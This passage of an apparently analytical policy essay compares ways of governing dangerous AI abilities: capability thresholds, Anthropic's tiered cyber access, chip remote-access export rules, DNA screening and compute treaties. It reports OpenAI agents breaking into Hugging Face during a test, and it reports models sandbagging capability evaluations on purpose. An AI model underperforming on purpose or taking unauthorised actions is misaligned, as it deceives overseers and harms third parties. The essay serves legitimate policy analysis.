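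OpenAI did some of this voluntarily with Astra. It reported the flaws the model had found to the software's maintainers, and said it would have government agencies test the model. But a report that a model can find software flaws is harder to act on than a report of one flaw, because no single maintainer can fix the problem. A reporting law would also need a clear definition of a dangerous ability. Without one, cautious companies might report everything and others very little.

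Some duties are already legal requirements. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice on general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Under this framework, the company documents how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and it also engages outside testers. The law therefore adds some accountability, but Anthropic still writes the protocols and brings in the testers.

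Biology models can fall outside these rules. Pannu and colleagues note that the EU act excludes models used only for scientific research. In the United States, the 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the later export entry for weights. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

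### Missing entries and worn-out tests

A set of capability thresholds has fewer and broader entries than a chemical schedule, but someone still has to think of each entry. OpenAI's framework tracks biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself, so a dangerous ability of another kind would not trigger any of its thresholds.

People can also miss a route to harm within an entry. OpenAI's February safeguards were mainly meant to stop malicious users. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a hacking test that involved no malicious user. OpenAI believes its safeguards for customers would have prevented this, which suggests they weren't active during the test. The company had not yet rated any model Critical, so its framework required safeguards only before release. Within weeks of the break-in, it added the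 model's own unauthorised actions to its threat analysis. This was far faster than states amended the chemical schedules after Salisbury, but both changes came only after an attack.

Tests become outdated faster than the thresholds they are meant to check. By September, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests that GPT-5.3-Codex had been the first to pass in February. On Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the company's threshold on harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, says the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This makes better use of mixed evidence, but it gives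 outsiders fewer definite commitments to hold the company to.

If every new model passes a test, a threshold based on that test no longer helps anyone decide which models need extra care. Defenders of thresholds can reply that a saturated test still serves as a warning, and that a developer can assume the worst until a better test exists, but this works only for a while.

Unlike a chemical such as thiodiglycol, a model can also perform below its real ability when tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately gave poor answers to questions about biology or chemistry. Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI's testers pushed it to. Even without deception, OpenAI acknowledges that test results are a lower limit, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. If they do, the developer of a hosted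 model can raise its rating and tighten the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

### Who decides, and who is left out

The company that decides whether its model is dangerous also profits from selling it. At OpenAI, company leaders judge both how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate, with advice from a committee that is also made up of company leaders. Owners of chemical plants also report on their own activities, but international inspectors can check their declarations.

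Outside testers partly fill that role. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities and Irregular tested its hacking abilities. Each published or supplied results that readers can compare with OpenAI's, but neither had the power to overrule the company. They also can't easily show the public what they tested, because a detailed test of dangerous knowledge is itself an information hazard. For this reason, OpenAI shares its detailed biological attack scenarios only with selected outsiders. Pannu and colleagues suggest that governments provide a secure system for developers to share their tests with one another and with officials.

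The best evidence in favour of self-assessment is that OpenAI gave Astra a rating that led it to delay parts of the model's development and accept new safeguards that would interrupt some legitimate work. But it chose that rating in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when it was under unusual pressure to be careful. A company with closer competitors and no recent scandal might interpret the same evidence about a model differently.

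None of this applies to developers who have adopted no thresholds. Pannu and colleagues report that more than 100 people, many of them academics who build biology models, have signed a voluntary promise to test for safety and security problems before release. The promise doesn't define which abilities are dangerous, and the norm in academia is to publish code and weights.

OpenAI's thresholds can't slow those developers, but they can give everyone else some warning. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it predicted that its models would reach High in hacking "in the near future", and it applied that rating less than three months later. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the leaders in hacking by four to seven months. If so, by September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, anyone may have been able to download a model roughly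 as capable as the one OpenAI had rated High in February.

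## Controls on access and physical bottlenecks, and preparation for spread

Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when a model needs safeguards, but they must then choose the safeguards. A developer that still controls the weights can offer the dangerous ability only to users it has checked, limit what they do and keep records. This approach, called managed access, does not help once comparable weights are public. Governments can then try to control the physical things needed to use the ability, such as chips or made-to-order DNA. They can also use the time before an ability becomes common to strengthen defences.

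### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a well-documented example of managed access. In early April 2026 about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, as Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports, and they used it to scan their own software for flaws. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a similar scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most hacking work, because the skills that help a defender to fix a flaw also help an attacker to exploit it. Approved users get fewer blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the levels:

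| Level | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | Anyone | Reviewing code, fixing known problems and finding flaws in one's own source code |
| Defense Access | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
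| Specialized Access | A few organisations with authority to test high-risk systems, such as power grids | Testing those systems, with the fewest blocks |

The checks become stricter at each level. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), Defense Access requires proof of identity, while Red Team Access also requires verification of the company and a phishing-resistant login. Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest level together with the US government. It normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and it can close an account. OpenAI has also limited access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

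Anthropic tested its access levels by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated hacking operations five times each. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is effectively the same as the model's 67.6% success rate with no safeguards. An approved red team gets nearly everything the model can do, except a few actions that Anthropic still blocks, such as deploying ransomware. At that level, protection depends almost entirely on choosing and monitoring users well.

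The four successes under Defense Access also matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 57% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the successes may all have come on the easiest operations, and someone who kept trying would leave a record of blocked requests. The test also doesn't show how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work, because every task was an attack.

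Managed access makes an AI capability more like a controlled material. Suppose Anthropic approves 500 organisations, and 1% of them misuse the model or lose control of an account each year. That makes about five incidents a year, and Anthropic can end each one by withdrawing access. If the same 500 organisations held the weights, a single leak could permanently end control over who uses the model. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of managed access, because a user keeps any attack code already obtained, and a large customer might distil the model before anyone noticed.

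### Who is left out, and for how long

Individual researchers can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. Organisations outside the United States face a different barrier. The operator of a foreign power grid, for example, needs a review involving American officials before it can use the least restricted models on its own equipment. BT was the first British firm to join Glasswing publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). It did so in June, two months after the programme began, although other British firms may have joined without announcing it.

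Small organisations with no security staff are unlikely to apply for access. They still benefit when their software suppliers find and fix flaws, but this helps a hospital that uses a common operating system more than one that relies on old equipment whose maker has closed. A company can't solve the problem just by approving more people, because wider access helps more defenders but also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

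Vetting applicants stops protecting an ability once someone publishes weights that provide it, because a refused applicant can download them instead. At the AI Security Institute's estimated lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would catch up with the April version of Mythos between August and November 2026. The evidence is mixed. Kimi K3, released in July, carried out a complete attack on a simulated network but couldn't build working attacks on the software behind Chrome.

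Anthropic can then apply the same checks to a newer model, as it has with Mythos 5.1. Managed access can therefore keep defenders a few months ahead as long as the best developers stay in front and keep their weights secure, but any particular ability eventually becomes public.

### Chips, and the rented kind

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced AI chips are an obvious candidate because large models need them for both training and use, and officials can count them. Like the chemical schedules, a control list for chips covers physical items.

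The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, but it has sometimes loosened the restrictions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain licences for China and Macau that officials had previously refused by default. It also capped shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that firms headquartered in China also needed a licence for chips delivered to their offices elsewhere.

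These rules handled chip rental poorly. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips as operators built data centres to serve such customers. These customers got the computing power without receiving a chip, much as a chatbot's user gets answers without receiving the model's weights.

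In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule against this practice. Its stated aim was to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS (2026)). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and BIS is taking comments until January. It works roughly as follows:

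- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.
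- The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.
- A data centre that already provides this much computing to such companies has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue.
- Chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

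National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers access through intermediaries. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them for these customers. Regulators do much the same job when they track thiodiglycol from the reactor to the ink factory.

The same rule deleted ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, ending uncertainty about the entry's status. American export law now has a detailed control on the chips used to produce weights but no list entry for the weights themselves.

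### What the chip limit would allow

By the National Law Review's estimate, 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips exceed the limit. A tenant with 757 of them, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second as in the earlier illustration, would need about ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. To match the 3.3 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3, however, it would need only

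3.3 × 10^24 / (757 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^7 seconds,

or about four months. The limit would therefore hamper a frontier project while leaving room for a model that was competitive at the end of 2024. It would do less to stop people from running models that already exist. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 chips, so a tenant under the limit could run about eleven copies if those chips were H100s. A hacker may need only one.

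The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. The National Law Review interprets the rule as still allowing a Chinese company to rent computing power from an American site. Smuggling is another way to evade the rule, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions the recent discovery of restricted Nvidia chips in a data centre that China Telecom uses. We can't yet tell how well the rule works, and a drop in declared rentals to Chinese firms wouldn't by itself show whether they had lost the computing power or hidden it.

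BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously told companies that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new powers, but the act has not become law. BIS seems to have a better argument than Lutnick had for restricting access to Fable 5, because the chips crossed a border under American rules. But it is less clear that an operator "transfers" a chip by renting it to a new customer when the chip stays in the same rack.

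Much of the burden falls on chip sellers and foreign data centres, which must now investigate their customers' customers. The rule exempts data centres that provide these companies only with systems for recommending products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This exemption makes sense for ordinary commerce, but inspectors would have to tell from outside whether a rented chip was being used to rank videos or train a chatbot.

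### DNA suppliers as a bottleneck

A genetic sequence is information that anyone can copy, but using it in a laboratory usually requires physical DNA. Berman calls the companies that make DNA gatekeepers because they receive each order and decide whether to fill it. Controls on DNA orders can still work after a sequence, or an AI model that can design one, has become public.

DNA suppliers have often filled orders they should have questioned. Berman recalls that in 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that it was easy to order fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. A buyer would still need considerable skill to do any harm with such fragments.

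DNA is a weaker bottleneck than chips because there are so many suppliers. Suppose that each one has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous order. A customer who tries ten of them, each deciding independently, has a

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

chance that at least one will ship it. Berman describes this as a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least regulated country. Making each supplier more careful helps, but it may help more to have suppliers report refused orders, so that the second company knows what the first one saw.

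Governments could go further and license the customers. Berman thinks this would severely restrict the market, which seems likely because so many ordinary laboratories order DNA. As a milder measure, public funders could require scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. This would give suppliers a commercial reason to screen all orders, including those from attackers who wouldn't follow the rule themselves.

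Benchtop machines threaten this arrangement because the maker of the machine becomes the last company able to check anything. Berman notes that people are discussing whether to build screening into the machines or the online services connected to them. Requiring this would be much easier before thousands of laboratories own machines without it.

### Treaties to limit computing

Export controls bind only companies that the government issuing them can reach. Several researchers have proposed treaties that would restrict AI computing everywhere. They mainly worry that people will lose control of very advanced AI, but limiting training would also slow the development of abilities that criminals could misuse.

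*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would register chips and their buyers, limit production, and require hardware that blocks training beyond a set amount. An expert panel would revise this limit, since any fixed limit becomes outdated as training methods improve. The panel could use broad tests of ability to see when developers had matched an older model's performance with less computing.

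*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a treaty led by the United States and China. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI algorithms.

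The case that such a treaty could be verified rests mostly on experience with nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest inspection systems in three kinds of nuclear treaty had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier system concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. This supports Scher and colleagues' insistence on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. The record may look better than it was, because it leaves out any violations that were never discovered.

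Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and on governments having a limited inspection system in place that they could expand quickly. Inspection is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because the computing a model needs keeps falling, whereas inspectors can plan around the amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for exactly this reason. They use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. An ability that takes 10^24 operations when the treaty begins would take 10^22 after *t* years, where

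3^*t* = 10^24 / 10^22 = 100, so *t* ≈ 4.2.

In a little over four years, people could acquire, without approval, an ability that the treaty was meant to ban. A single discovery could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of progress by one estimate. An expert panel could keep lowering the limit, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, but it would eventually apply to ordinary computers.

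One objection to banning research is that it means controlling knowledge, which limits on chips were supposed to avoid. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the treaty needs it and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview those people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies.

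That is still a lot of people to watch. If 10,000 people were keeping a secret, Grimes's lowest leak rate implies about one leak every 25 years, and his highest implies two or three a year. Independent discovery would probably be a bigger problem than leaks, since AI researchers in many countries have training, published papers and their own computers. In the United States, restrictions on research papers would also face a much stronger free-speech challenge than restrictions on model weights.

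Under the proposal, inspectors could check medium-sized training runs against a whitelist of approved methods. The whitelist would create little attention hazard, a familiar weakness of lists, because it wouldn't tell anyone which new ideas are dangerous. But it would work only for training that inspectors can see, and someone could make an important discovery with a few chips or none.

The treaty's limit on future training would also do nothing about abilities that have already spread. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, is above the threshold for the proposed ban, but its weights are already public. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to agree to such a limit.

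### Using the months before an ability spreads

If an ability will become common in about half a year, governments and companies can use that time to prepare by repairing software, stocking vaccines and antidotes, and improving attack detection. This reduces the harm from a leak without requiring anyone to prevent it. Unlike the other methods, preparation also helps against an attacker who discovers the ability independently.

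Glasswing is an example of this in software. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. These are Anthropic's numbers about its own product, but even a much smaller total would be useful to defenders.

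Repair has been slower. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches so far, about 7% of the flaws found. The true share may be higher, since the data come from 33 organisations that classified their findings in different ways. Taken at face value, the figure amounts to about 1,550 patches a month over six months. Even if every patch had fixed a severe flaw, about 24,000 severe flaws would remain, and fixing them at that pace would take another 15 months, two to four times the estimated lag.

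Anthropic (2026) concedes that the programme has not yet reduced the risk enough, although finding flaws is easier than ever. On 8 October the company began another effort, which offers free scans to open-source projects and sends engineers to help protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. The engineers may matter more than the scans, because a volunteer who maintains a popular program can't use a thousand new reports if she hardly has time for the old ones, and a water company may be unable to update a control system without shutting it down.

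Patches also have to reach users before attackers can turn them into working attacks, as GLM-5.3 did with published Firefox fixes. Each fix therefore starts a second, shorter race, which defenders can win in days if the software updates itself. Owners of industrial equipment may take years to install a patch.

Scher and colleagues consider preparation worthwhile but insufficient. They accept that people might eventually secure all critical software, but expect a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet repaired. They also think some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will always favour the attacker. They seem right about the period of unrepaired systems, and the patch figures support them. But this is a better argument for starting early than for giving up on preparation, since every flaw repaired before then leaves less to attack.

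Preparation is harder in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to deploy than a software patch. It has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, and a changed virus may partly escape it. If a defence takes three years to develop and the ability to attack spreads in seven months, people are exposed for nearly two and a half years. Stockpiling vaccines avoids much of that delay for known viruses, but it isn't possible for viruses that don't exist yet.

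General defences are more promising there. Protective masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks can work against a virus nobody has identified, so governments can buy them without knowing or revealing which threat they expect. Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. Von Csefalvay argued that existing antidotes may still work against new nerve agents.

The lag between closed and open models in biology is also too uncertain to plan a vaccine programme around. Defending against a new virus is slow, but its maker usually has to get a sample or made-to-order DNA from someone, so governments have a reason to spend more on screening in biology. In software, they have a reason to spend more on repair, because hackers need no scarce material and defenders can fix software quickly.

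Preparation can also create an information hazard. A government that orders a large stock of one antidote hints at what it fears, and a list of unrepaired flaws in power stations would help attackers as much as engineers. Someone also has to pay for defences against attacks that may never happen, and it is often not the company whose model made those defences necessary.

### The methods compared

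| Method | What it acts on | When it stops working | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item lists | Named substances, organisms, equipment or files | When people find an unlisted substitute, or copies become public | Makers, traders and researchers who handle listed items |
| Capability thresholds | A developer's decisions about building and releasing a model | When tests become too easy, or a developer without thresholds publishes a comparable model | Developers, and customers who face delays and refusals |
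| Managed access | Users of a hosted model | When comparable weights become public | The developer that checks users, and honest users who don't qualify |
| Bottleneck controls | Chips, data centres and made-to-order DNA | When an attacker needs less of the item, makes it himself or finds a supplier that doesn't check | Suppliers and their legitimate customers |
| Preparation | Software, people and systems that an attacker might target | When attacks arrive before the defences, or no good defence exists | Governments, software maintainers and operators of essential services |
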